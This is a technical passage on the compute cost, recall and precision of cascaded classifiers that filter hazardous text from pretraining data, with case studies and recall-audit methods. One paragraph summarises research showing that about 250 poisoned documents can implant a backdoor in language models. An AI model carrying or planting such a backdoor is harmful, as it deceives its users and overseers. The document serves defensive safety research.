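Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the cost per token of running each stage. The first stage passes on a share f₁ of the corpus's tokens, and the second passes on a share f₂ of the tokens it receives. These shares are the escalation rates. For each token in the corpus, the cascade costs

cost = c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂c₃

The rates have to be shares of tokens because compute depends on the amount of text. Keyword lists flag long documents more often, so a list that flags 8% of documents may escalate 12% or more of the text.

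Putting an extra stage at the front saves money if the stage costs less than the work it spares the later ones:

c₁ < (1 − f₁) × (c₂ + f₂c₃)

A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters needs about a sixteenth as much arithmetic per token as one with eight billion, so running it first saves compute if it lets the larger one skip more than a sixteenth of the text. A keyword list needs far less arithmetic, so it easily saves more compute than it uses.

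In the simplest kind of cascade, the developer removes a document only if every stage flags it. Recall is then a product:

recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is one stage's recall, the share of hazardous documents it flags among those that reach it. If three stages each have 95% recall, the pipeline catches only 86% of the hazardous documents.

The product of the stages' recalls is exact only if the developer measures each recall on documents that the previous stage flagged. Suppose instead that a keyword list and a classifier, tested separately on the same hazardous documents, find 98% and 95% of them. Used in sequence, they catch 95% if the classifier also misses everything the list misses, 93% if they miss entirely different documents, and something in between if their misses partly overlap.

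Each stage can raise precision. If a stage flags a share r of the hazardous documents it receives and a share e of the harmless ones, it multiplies the odds that a flagged document is hazardous by r ÷ e. A stage that flags 95% of hazardous documents and 10% of harmless ones improves the odds 9.5-fold. Later stages can improve the odds further, but they can't recover a hazardous document that an earlier stage failed to flag. The early stages therefore need loose thresholds, even if they flag a lot of harmless text.

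A developer can limit the loss by letting the judge decide only the uncertain cases. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of hazardous documents and the judge catches 80% of the hazardous documents it receives. If everything flagged goes to the judge, the cascade catches 76%. If the classifier removes 70% outright and sends the other 25% to the judge, the cascade catches 90%. However, the classifier then also removes harmless documents with very high scores, which the judge might have kept.

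### A three-stage example

Consider an invented cascade for 15 trillion tokens, in which 0.2% of documents are hazardous. A keyword list flags 98% of the hazardous documents and 7.8% of the harmless ones. A 0.4-billion-parameter classifier then flags 95% and 10% of what it receives, and a judge flags 90% and 5%. For every million documents in the corpus, the numbers are:

| After this stage | Hazardous, still flagged | Harmless, still flagged | Precision | Recall so far |
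|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword list | 1,960 | 78,040 | 2.5% | 98% |
| Classifier | 1,862 | 7,804 | 19% | 93% |
| Judge | 1,676 | 390 | 81% | 84% |

If flagged documents are one and a half times as long as the average, the list escalates 12% of the tokens and the classifier passes on 12% of those. The cost estimates from the earlier sections then give:

| Stage | Cost of running it on everything | Share of tokens it processes | Cost in the cascade |
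|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword list | $30 | 100% | $30 |
| Classifier | $62,000 | 12% | $7,400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, instructions cached | $900,000 | 1.45% | $13,000 |

The total is about $20,500. The judge accounts for nearly two thirds of it while processing less than 1.5% of the text. Without the classifier in the middle, the judge would have to process everything the list flagged, at a cost of $108,000.

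Dropping the keyword list would add about $55,000 for the classifier, plus the cost of running the judge on anything extra the classifier flagged, and would raise recall by less than two percentage points. Dropping the judge would save $13,000 and raise recall from 84% to 93%, but the filter would remove about 170 billion more tokens of harmless text. A developer who has text to spare and worries mainly about missed hazards should probably drop the judge.

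### How Yandex avoided 200,000 GPU-hours

One of the largest filtering cascades with published compute figures selects pages to keep rather than pages to remove, but the compute is calculated the same way. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a November 2026 report from the Russian search company Yandex, describes an open-weight model for which the company wanted more web pages rich in facts.

The developers first checked how many such pages they already had. They searched the web for pages that answered their test questions, confirmed that training on these pages raised a model's scores, and looked for them in the corpus. Only 35% were in the final version. The filters had discarded another 24%, and the remaining 41% were missing from the raw data. The filters therefore kept only about 59% of the useful pages that reached them.

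Yandex next had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with eight billion. Their overall test scores were similar, but they ranked documents differently. The documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent improvements in training, and the smaller classifier had been rejecting some of them.

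Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, or about $550,000 at the H100 price of $2.74 an hour. Training the AliceAI model itself would take a similar amount of compute. The model uses about three billion parameters per token and had 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining, which by the training formula would take about 220,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

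Yandex instead built a cascade with loose thresholds in its early stages, so that the eight-billion-parameter classifier processed only about 5% of the corpus. This cut the compute more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. At 5% of the full-corpus compute, the large classifier would still have needed about 10,000 GPU-hours, so the earlier stages together probably used at most about 10,000.

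The 95% is presumably measured against what the large classifier would have selected alone, so it doesn't count that classifier's mistakes. Reaching it is still demanding, because each stage of a three-stage cascade would need an average recall above 98%. Losing one useful page in 20 hardly matters to a developer collecting facts, but the same loss in a hazard filter would leave one hazardous document in 20 in the corpus, in addition to those the best classifier misses.

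### Guaranteed accuracy and realised savings

Database researchers study cascades under the name "semantic filtering", which means finding the documents in a collection that fit a plain-language description. In the usual design, a small model scores each document. The system counts documents above an upper threshold as matches and those below a lower one as non-matches, and sends the rest to a large model. It sets the thresholds using a sample that the large model has labelled. Some systems guarantee, with a probability such as 95%, that the cascade will agree with the large model on at least a chosen share of documents.

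These guarantees can make a cascade use more compute than it needs. In *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) attribute part of the excess to earlier systems adding a safety margin to the estimated error rate even at scores for which the sample already contains plenty of labels. As a result, those systems send too many documents to the large model. Kim and colleagues add a margin only where labels are scarce. They also try a simple clustering method first and train a classifier only for the harder questions, reusing the labels they have already collected. On three collections of 10,000 documents, with a target of 90% agreement, their method was 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier one and met the target on 95% of questions. They estimate that an ideal cascade could be another 4 to 20 times as fast.

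The thresholds also affect one another, because loosening the first changes which documents reach the second. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the cheapest pair of thresholds that meets the target. Its first stage gives a small model only the most relevant passages, the second gives the same model the whole document, and the third calls the large model. Across 13 test settings, an average of 14.6% of documents reached the third stage, and the cascade's answers matched the reference labels 93.8% of the time. He, Zhong and colleagues warn that their cost totals are modelled, not audited bills.

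The gap between possible and realised savings is clearest in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, where Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare four systems. They had large models label all 254,369 documents in ten collections. They used these labels to calculate how many large-model calls each system would have avoided with the best possible thresholds, and compared that with how many it did avoid. The main tests targeted 95% agreement.

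Two of the systems, LOTUS and BARGAIN, use the same small model to score documents, and their potential savings differed by less than two percentage points on every collection. Yet LOTUS avoided 83% of large-model calls on average, and BARGAIN avoided 49%. BARGAIN was slightly more reliable, meeting the target in 98.8% of runs against 98.2% for LOTUS, though LOTUS's failures were concentrated in two collections of long, difficult documents. How a developer sets the thresholds can therefore matter as much as which classifier it uses.

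Avoiding 83% of the calls to the large model saves less than 83% of the money, because the small model still has to process every document. In these tests, the small model cost $0.08 per million input tokens and the large one $0.29. By the cascade formula, LOTUS would cut input-token costs by about 56% and BARGAIN by about 22%, before the cost of labelling the sample. Hou and colleagues found that LOTUS cost more than BARGAIN on four of the ten collections, even though it avoided more calls on all ten. Task Cascade, a third system that uses a language-model agent to design extra stages, cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the large model on every document.

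Set-up should matter far less in pretraining. Designing and testing a cascade takes about the same work for 12 billion documents as for 90,000, the size of the largest of these collections. The compute needed for the first stage does grow with the corpus, which is a good reason to start with a keyword list rather than a small language model.

The guarantees are less useful for hazard filtering, for two reasons. They cover agreement with the large model, so if the judge misapplies the definition of a hazard, the cascade will reproduce its mistakes. They also usually concern overall accuracy. If 0.2% of documents are hazardous, a filter that flags nothing agrees with a perfect judge 99.8% of the time and passes any of these targets. The cascade from He and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. On one question to which "yes" was rare, it was 90.7% accurate, but its F1 score, averaged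 over "yes" and "no", was only 0.59. A developer should set a target for recall instead, which LOTUS and BARGAIN both allow.

Some documents will need the large model however well the developer sets the thresholds. Hou and colleagues found that the best thresholds would have avoided over 95% of calls to the large model for the documents on which it was most confident, but less than 35% for those on which it was least confident. Most web pages are obviously harmless, so a hazard filter can classify them with little compute. Dual-use research papers are more likely to be hard to classify.

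### EleutherAI's two-stage filter

EleutherAI's filter for hazardous biology has only two stages, and the group reports its design and compute in unusual detail. To build the keyword list, EleutherAI had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of its expert-selected papers, then check in a second round whether each term was relevant on its own. EleutherAI then compared the hazardous papers with ordinary biology papers and kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their appearances in the hazardous ones.

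On test documents held back from this process, the list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and their rewrites, and 44% when the test also included web documents. Neither figure measures the list's precision on the web, because about a third or more of the test documents were hazardous. The web documents in the test also came from a sample the list had already flagged, so it necessarily flagged all of them again, which alone accounts for the drop in precision.

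The Llama judge called 11% of the flagged web documents hazardous, which is a better guide to the list's precision on web text. In the pretraining corpus, the list flagged 8.42% of documents, or about 35 million. If 11% of those were hazardous, hazardous documents would make up roughly 1% of the corpus, far more than the 0.2% in the invented example. EleutherAI's definition is broad, since it includes biology that is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

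The second stage is ModernBERT-large, which EleutherAI fine-tuned to score the flagged documents. It set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter removes a document if any chunk of it scores even slightly above 1%. EleutherAI chose this value because it removed about 5% of the text for annealing, a final stage of training on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and instructions. A stricter test for removal, with a threshold of 0.5, removed much less:

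| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword list only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| List, then ModernBERT at 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| List, then ModernBERT at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At the lower threshold, ModernBERT returned nearly half of the flagged annealing documents to the corpus. EleutherAI doesn't report recall for this stage, so readers can't calculate the recall of the whole cascade.

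EleutherAI deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Random examples of documents that even the two-stage filter removed include a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about how to stop others from reverse-engineering software. Most of the annealing documents it removed were scientific papers.

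### Under 1% of the arithmetic, 18% of the time

Building and running the two-stage filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP needed to train one of EleutherAI's models. The main text of the paper presents the 0.83% as the compute for filtering with ModernBERT, but a table in the appendix shows that scanning was the smaller part:

| Task | FLOP | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelling web documents with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
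| Generating synthetic documents with Llama | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Scanning flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
| Scanning flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

About 70% of the compute went into building the classifier. The scan itself used only 0.25% as much compute as training.

The table's largest item, generating the synthetic documents, may be too high. The table lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama for this step, but according to the description of the method, an eight-billion-parameter version wrote the documents. If the smaller model wrote them and the table's figure was calculated for the larger one, the true figure is almost nine times lower, and the total falls to about 0.45% of training. On the other hand, the table has no separate entry for extracting the keywords. At about 6,000 tokens per paper, one pass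 of the large Llama over the 15,231 papers would add around 5% to the total.

The flagged documents also appear to have been longer than average, judging by the FLOP figures. By the rule of two FLOP per parameter per token, ModernBERT could process about 88 billion tokens with 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 17.5% of the pretraining corpus, although the list flagged only 8.42% of the documents. There is the same twofold difference in the annealing data. Estimating the compute from the share of documents would therefore have given about half the actual figure.

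The filter looks much more demanding when measured in time. It took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours that EleutherAI needed to train one model.

Both figures can be right, because the first measures arithmetic and the second measures how long the processors were occupied. If the 2,880 GPU-hours covered only the scan, the H100s averaged less than 1% of their peak speed, whereas they reached 56% during training.

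EleutherAI doesn't explain the difference, which has several likely causes. The GPUs may have sat idle while CPUs searched for keywords. A program that finds all the terms in one pass should need only about five core-hours for this much text, but one that searches for each term separately could take thousands of times as long. EleutherAI may also have run the scan in 32-bit arithmetic, as it did when training the classifier. An H100's standard peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. Loading files, splitting text into tokens and padding short chunks would have added more time.

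The paper doesn't report how the day and a half was divided between the two stages, how many CPU cores the search used, whether the run included any of the work with Llama, or whether all 80 GPUs were busy throughout. The training figure is a little too low, because EleutherAI calculated it from the processors' average speed, which leaves out time lost to crashes and restarts. Filtering's true share of the time was therefore probably somewhat below 18%.

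At $2.74 an hour, the filtering run would cost about $7,900 and one training run about $43,000. EleutherAI had little reason to make the filter faster. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs used to develop it, and the contract for the pretraining runs came to $476,000.

A group that rents GPUs by the hour could spend much less by finishing the keyword search on ordinary CPUs first. ModernBERT's arithmetic for both sets of flagged documents would take 54 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Even if the run took 2.7 times as long, the ratio found in the large classifier scans described earlier, the bill would be about $400.

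At this scale, the keyword list doesn't save much money either. Running ModernBERT on all 500 billion pretraining tokens would take about 750 GPU-hours on the same assumptions and cost around $2,000. The list saves about $1,700 of that but misses at least 2% of the hazardous documents. A group with a small corpus could reasonably skip the list and classify every document.

### Does the second stage make a better model?

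EleutherAI trained models on several combinations of the two filters and tested them on the biology part of WMDP. Models can often guess the answers from the wording of the options, so EleutherAI used two harder versions of the test. One leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other has the model rate each answer without showing it the other options. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

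The results table on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's download page for the unfiltered model, gives the average score on the two versions of WMDP, the score on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), and the average score across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
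| List only | List only | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List only | Two stages | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Two stages | List only | 31.0% | 43.2% | 56.2% |
| Two stages, threshold 0.5 | Two stages, threshold 0.5 | 33.7% | 44.1% | 55.8% |

Among these models, the one with the lowest WMDP score was trained on data filtered with only the keyword list. Its accuracy above chance was two thirds lower than the unfiltered model's, and the filtering required no GPU scan of the training text. For the model with the second-lowest score, the classifier was run only on the annealing data, a scan that would take about five H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

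The list's lead is too small to show that it suppresses hazardous knowledge better. The first four filtered models in the table score within about one percentage point of one another on WMDP, and chance alone could produce that difference with roughly 900 questions in one version of the test and 1,100 in the other. When EleutherAI tested models before annealing, the two-stage filter scored lower (29.1%) than the list alone (29.5%). Adding the classifier seems to have made little difference to how much hazardous knowledge the model learned.

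The threshold made a bigger difference. With ModernBERT's threshold at 0.5, the filter removed less than 1% of pretraining documents, but the model lost about 40% of its accuracy above chance. The keyword list removed nearly nine times as many documents and raised the loss to 67%. The highest-scoring documents evidently contributed a large share of the knowledge, but many lower-scoring ones also contributed.

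The second stage helped preserve general knowledge. The two models whose annealing data was filtered only by the keyword list each scored 43.2% on MMLU, 1.7 points below the unfiltered model. The loss almost disappeared in the model that used the list for pretraining data and both stages for annealing data. This makes sense because scientific papers make up nearly a quarter of the annealing text, and the list flags many harmless ones. EleutherAI also replaced the text removed from that model's annealing data with documents that the list had flagged but ModernBERT had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same.

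The general average is less informative because most of its variation comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores ranged from 47% to 54% with no clear relation to the filter, so the higher average of some filtered models is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

For a small research model, the cheapest good choice is probably the setup that came second on WMDP, which uses the keyword list for most of the web text and the classifier for the smaller, more scientific part. The choice changes for a large corpus. If the list again flagged 17.5% of the tokens, using it alone on 15 trillion tokens would discard 2.6 trillion, most of them harmless. Running the classifier on the flagged text would cost about $11,000 and, if it cleared documents at the same rate as in the annealing data, would return nearly half of the flagged documents to the corpus.

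## How much recall is needed, and how to measure it

Nobody yet knows what share of hazardous text a filter must catch to keep a large model from learning the material. In experiments with small models, a slightly less accurate filter was much less effective, and researchers disagree about whether larger models make the problem better or worse. Recall is also hard to measure, because a good filter leaves very few hazardous documents in the data. A language model can search a large sample for about $40, but having experts check the same sample would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

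### Three misses in 150,000 documents

To estimate recall, a developer has to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter removed and how many it missed. The number removed is fairly easy to estimate. If one removed document in ten is hazardous, a random sample of 1,000 removed documents contains about 100 hazardous ones, which is enough to estimate the total removed to within about 20%.

The hazardous documents that a filter misses are scattered among the documents it keeps. If 0.1% of all documents are hazardous and recall is 98%, the filter misses 0.1% × 2% = 0.002% of the corpus, or one document in 50,000. A reviewer would have to check about 150,000 kept documents to expect to find three misses.

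The smallest useful sample is one expected to contain about three misses. Such a sample will contain none about 5% of the time, so a developer who finds none in 150,000 documents can be 95% confident that recall is at least 98%. If the developer finds exactly three, recall could be anywhere from 94% to 99.6%. A sample ten times as large, with 30 misses, would narrow the range to between 97.2% and 98.6%.

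The required sample grows quickly as the hazard gets rarer or the filter gets better:

| Prevalence | Sample at 90% recall | At 98% recall | At 99.5% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 6 million |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the corpus, so an audit takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's.

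Running a 70-billion-parameter judge on 150,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would take about 15 H100-hours and cost about $40. Experts spending two minutes on each document would take 5,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $500,000. That is eight times the estimated cost of scanning 15 trillion tokens with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier.

One compromise is to have the judge read everything and experts check only what it flags. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, the experts have about 1,500 of these to check, which takes 50 hours and costs $5,000. The judge will also fail to flag some hazardous documents. If it catches 80% of them, the developer should divide the number of confirmed misses by 0.8 to estimate the total.

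That 80% is hard to measure for the same reason as the filter's recall, because the judge's misses are among more than 148,000 documents that it called harmless. A developer can test the judge on documents that the filter removed and experts confirmed as hazardous. These are probably easier to recognise than the ones the filter missed, so the result will tend to be too high.

### Sampling near the threshold

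Misses should be more common among documents that scored just below the threshold, so a developer can find more misses by sampling those documents more heavily. In a corpus of 12 billion documents, with the same prevalence and recall as before, the filter misses 240,000 hazardous documents. If 80% of these are in the highest-scoring 1% of kept documents, a band of about 120 million, then about one document in 625 in that band is a miss, and a sample of 10,000 from it should contain about 16.

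The developer checked one in 12,000 documents in the band, so each of the 16 misses represents 12,000 documents, and the estimate for the band is 192,000 misses. This weighting is essential because applying the rate of one in 625 to the whole corpus would give 19 million misses, more than the total number of hazardous documents in it.

The other 99% of kept documents still need a random sample. They contain the remaining 48,000 misses, about one in every 250,000 documents, which are the classifier's worst errors. A sample of 150,000 would probably contain none, and the developer could then claim a recall of at least about 96%. If the sample did contain one, that document would represent 79,000 others and raise the estimated number of misses by 40%.

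In a cascade, the classifier doesn't score documents that the keyword list didn't flag. The developer can run it on a random 1% of them, which would cost about $600 for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and then have the judge and experts check the highest-scoring ones. This also tests the keyword list, which the developer can't do by checking only flagged documents.

### Test documents that are too easy

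Published recall figures usually come from test sets in which hazardous documents are common. With 500 hazardous test documents, a measured recall of 98% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Testing this way takes far less work than an audit, but the result applies only to documents like those in the test set.

The 98% recall of EleutherAI's keyword list applies only to scientific papers and a language model's rewrites of them, because the list had already flagged all the web documents in the test. It doesn't measure how often the list would miss a forum post that describes the same technique in everyday words. Tests on synthetic documents can also be misleading. The judge that did best on Chen and colleagues' synthetic test made their filter worse when they used it on the real corpus.

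Scientific text can be harder to classify than web text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford's best token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages but 0.856 on a mixture that was about three quarters academic text.

A developer should measure recall separately for each kind of text. Suppose a filter catches 98% of hazardous papers and 80% of hazardous forum posts. If the hazardous text in a test set is 90% papers and 10% forum posts, the filter's measured recall is about 96%. If the hazardous text in the corpus is split evenly between the two, its recall on the corpus is 89%.

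### What missed text does to the model

Recall matters only because of what the model learns from the hazardous documents the filter misses. The most detailed evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles equally well. A 30-fold compute slowdown means the filtered model used 30 times that much.

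Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold for the largest models, and replacing single tokens with a placeholder caused one of over 7,000-fold. These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered documents was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the one trained with token replacement was about as capable as an unfiltered model of 22 million. The main series included no model that small, so the 7,000-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation and is less certain than the 30-fold one.

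Medical text that the document classifier missed probably explains much of the difference. The classifier flagged only 18% of all documents, but 37% of all documents had more than a tenth of their tokens in medical text. At least 19% of all documents therefore passed the filter with that much medical text.

The difference was smaller when the models answered questions. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance. In written answers to health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, while document filtering reduced correct answers by less. Tests of how well a model predicts medical text may exaggerate the benefit of token filtering, because the model is never trained to produce the removed words. The exams may hide a real difference, because models scoring near chance have little room to do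 worse.

Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of labelling errors directly. They took the labels from their best token classifier, flipped some of them at random, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. The classifier was already wrong on about 11% of tokens. If they flipped a share r of the labels, the total error rate was

error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

Flipping 10% of the labels, for instance, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The compute slowdown fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the error rate, whether from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, divides the slowdown by about the same factor. The first few percentage points of error therefore matter most, and further errors make little difference to a filter that is already poor.

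Random flips imperfectly imitate a real classifier's mistakes. They let through a little of every medical topic and also remove harmless text. A real classifier may miss nearly all the text on one topic, such as a technique with an unusual name, and catch everything else. The model could then learn that topic thoroughly even though the overall error rate was low.

### Lowering the threshold or improving the classifier

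A developer with a poor classifier can still catch nearly all hazardous documents by lowering the threshold, but the filter then removes more harmless documents too. How many more depends on how well the classifier separates the two kinds. Suppose, for example, that the scores of hazardous and harmless documents form two bell curves of equal width. The table gives the share of harmless documents removed when the centres of the curves are two, three or four standard deviations apart.

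| Classifier | Harmless text lost at 90% recall | At 98% recall | At 99% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak (2 apart) | 24% | 52% | 63% |
| Medium (3 apart) | 4.3% | 17% | 25% |
| Strong (4 apart) | 0.3% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The weak classifier can match the strong one's recall of 98%, but only by removing half of the corpus.

Rathi and Radford argue that this trade can be worthwhile for a developer with enough training compute. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the hazardous text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In their tests, again with models of up to 521 million parameters, removing more tokens brought the models closer, as they grew, to the goal of being poor at medicine and good at everything else. At any one size, though, more aggressive filters also made the models worse at both medicine and everything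 else.

The claim that a bad classifier can be a good filter is partly an inference, because the experiments used the paper's best classifier at different thresholds. It also assumes that low-scoring hazardous text still scores higher than most harmless text. If a classifier doesn't recognise a subject at all, lowering the threshold enough to catch that subject also removes a great deal of other text.

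The alternative is to use a better classifier. In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford set each classifier's threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate classifiers filtered better, causing a larger loss of medical ability for the same amount of removed text. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered slightly worse, and the disadvantage grew with model size.

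Which option costs less depends mainly on the size of the model being trained, because flagged tokens left in the corpus still use training compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $12 million at $2.74 per H100-hour, so flagging another 1% of the tokens would waste about $120,000. Doubling the size of a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would add about $62,000 to the cost of the scan, and would pay for itself if it kept about half a percent of the tokens from being flagged.

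For a model the size of EleutherAI's, which costs about $43,000 to train, discarding an additional 1% of the tokens wastes only $430. Doubling the classifier's size would add about $2,000 to a full scan, so it would have to spare nearly 5% of the tokens to justify the expense. A small research project can therefore reasonably set a low threshold, as EleutherAI did. A larger classifier also isn't always much better. Rathi and Radford's largest had an F1 only 0.009 higher than one half its size, so the money may be better spent on improving the training examples.

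### Do larger models need a better filter?

Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, even though the classifier made mistakes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on these subjects but stayed close on general text.

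Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from facts found only in the removed text. Their experiments don't test how much harm missed documents do. They labelled text by its source, such as a research repository, so filtering removed every labelled document, though the web pages in the corpus presumably still contained a little of the same material. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

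Larger models may need filters with higher recall because they can learn more from each example. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a model learns almost nothing from a small, fact-rich part of its training data until those facts reach a certain frequency, then abruptly begins to learn them. This threshold falls with model size as a power law with an exponent slightly above one, so a model ten times as large can learn facts that are more than ten times rarer. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, recall would have to rise from 98% to at least 99.8% to protect the larger model equally well.

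*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives another reason for concern. It tested whether malicious documents in the training data could create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model produce useless output. About 250 documents were enough for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In the example of 12 billion documents, a filter with 98% recall would miss 240,000 hazardous ones.

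The comparison is loose. The attackers wrote every poisoned document to teach the model the same simple response. The hazardous documents that a filter misses contain different pieces of information, some of them wrong, and a model has to combine many of these pieces to be of practical help.

The two sides also measure different things. Compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and it can increase while both improve. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly. A very large filtered model could therefore be far behind an unfiltered model of the same size and still have enough knowledge to be dangerous.

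Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend might reverse, and that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, which gives monitoring software more to detect. That argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users can switch the monitoring off. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

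The experiments on both sides are small by current standards. The training formula gives about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Rathi and Radford's largest model, roughly a sixtieth of the figure for one of EleutherAI's models. Medicine is also a broad subject, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Evidence from the largest models is hard to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on K3, a model with nearly three trillion parameters. Removing cyberattack material lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's hacking test by less than ten points. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it still scored 81%, compared with 33.3% for K3. Most of the improvement over K3 therefore survived the removal, perhaps because it came from better programming in general.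 But K3 had already been pretrained, so this result shows little about what filtering from the start would have done.

Developers can't work out a safe recall from a model's size until someone tests filters with known error rates on much larger models. Until then, a cautious developer would aim for higher recall with a larger model and test the finished model for the removed knowledge, including after fine-tuning.

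### Training methods that tolerate missed labels

Some researchers have tried to make the model less sensitive to labelling errors. Their methods keep the flagged text in the corpus but confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) divide the text into three groups. When the model trains on flagged text, it uses all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text the classifier confidently rates as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Everything else, including any hazardous text the classifier missed, trains the whole model in the usual way.

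This method tolerates missed documents because the reserved weights come to specialise in predicting hazardous text. After that, training on an unlabelled hazardous document also changes mostly those weights, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from the document.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, their 64-million-parameter model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so leakage into the remaining weights was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by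 definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

The method makes a model slower to learn everything else. In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, their model was worse at biology than either of two models trained on filtered data, but it needed 5% to 6% more compute than an ordinary model to learn other subjects. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an extra 5% of compute would cost about $600,000, nearly ten times as much as the classifier scan. They describe the work as a proof of concept because the models were small.

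Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a separate removable module for each hazardous subject. They tested it on an 800-million-parameter model with half of the labels missing. With its modules removed, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that was 60% of the way through training. Ordinary filtering with the same labels was much less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one 85% of the way through training. Even with GRAM, then, missing half the labels leaves a good deal of knowledge about the hazardous subjects in the model.

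GRAM also lets a developer switch each module on or off. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, and a vetted laboratory could use one that includes virology. Training just five separately filtered versions would take five times as much compute. A developer who wants only one version, such as a group releasing open weights, saves no compute this way.

With either method, the developer still has to run a classifier to label a large share of the hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues' method also needs a set of documents confidently labeled harmless, which made up 25% of the English text in the language test and 10% of the other articles in the Wikipedia test. Harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags trains mainly the removable weights, so deleting those weights also removes some of the knowledge learned from that text.

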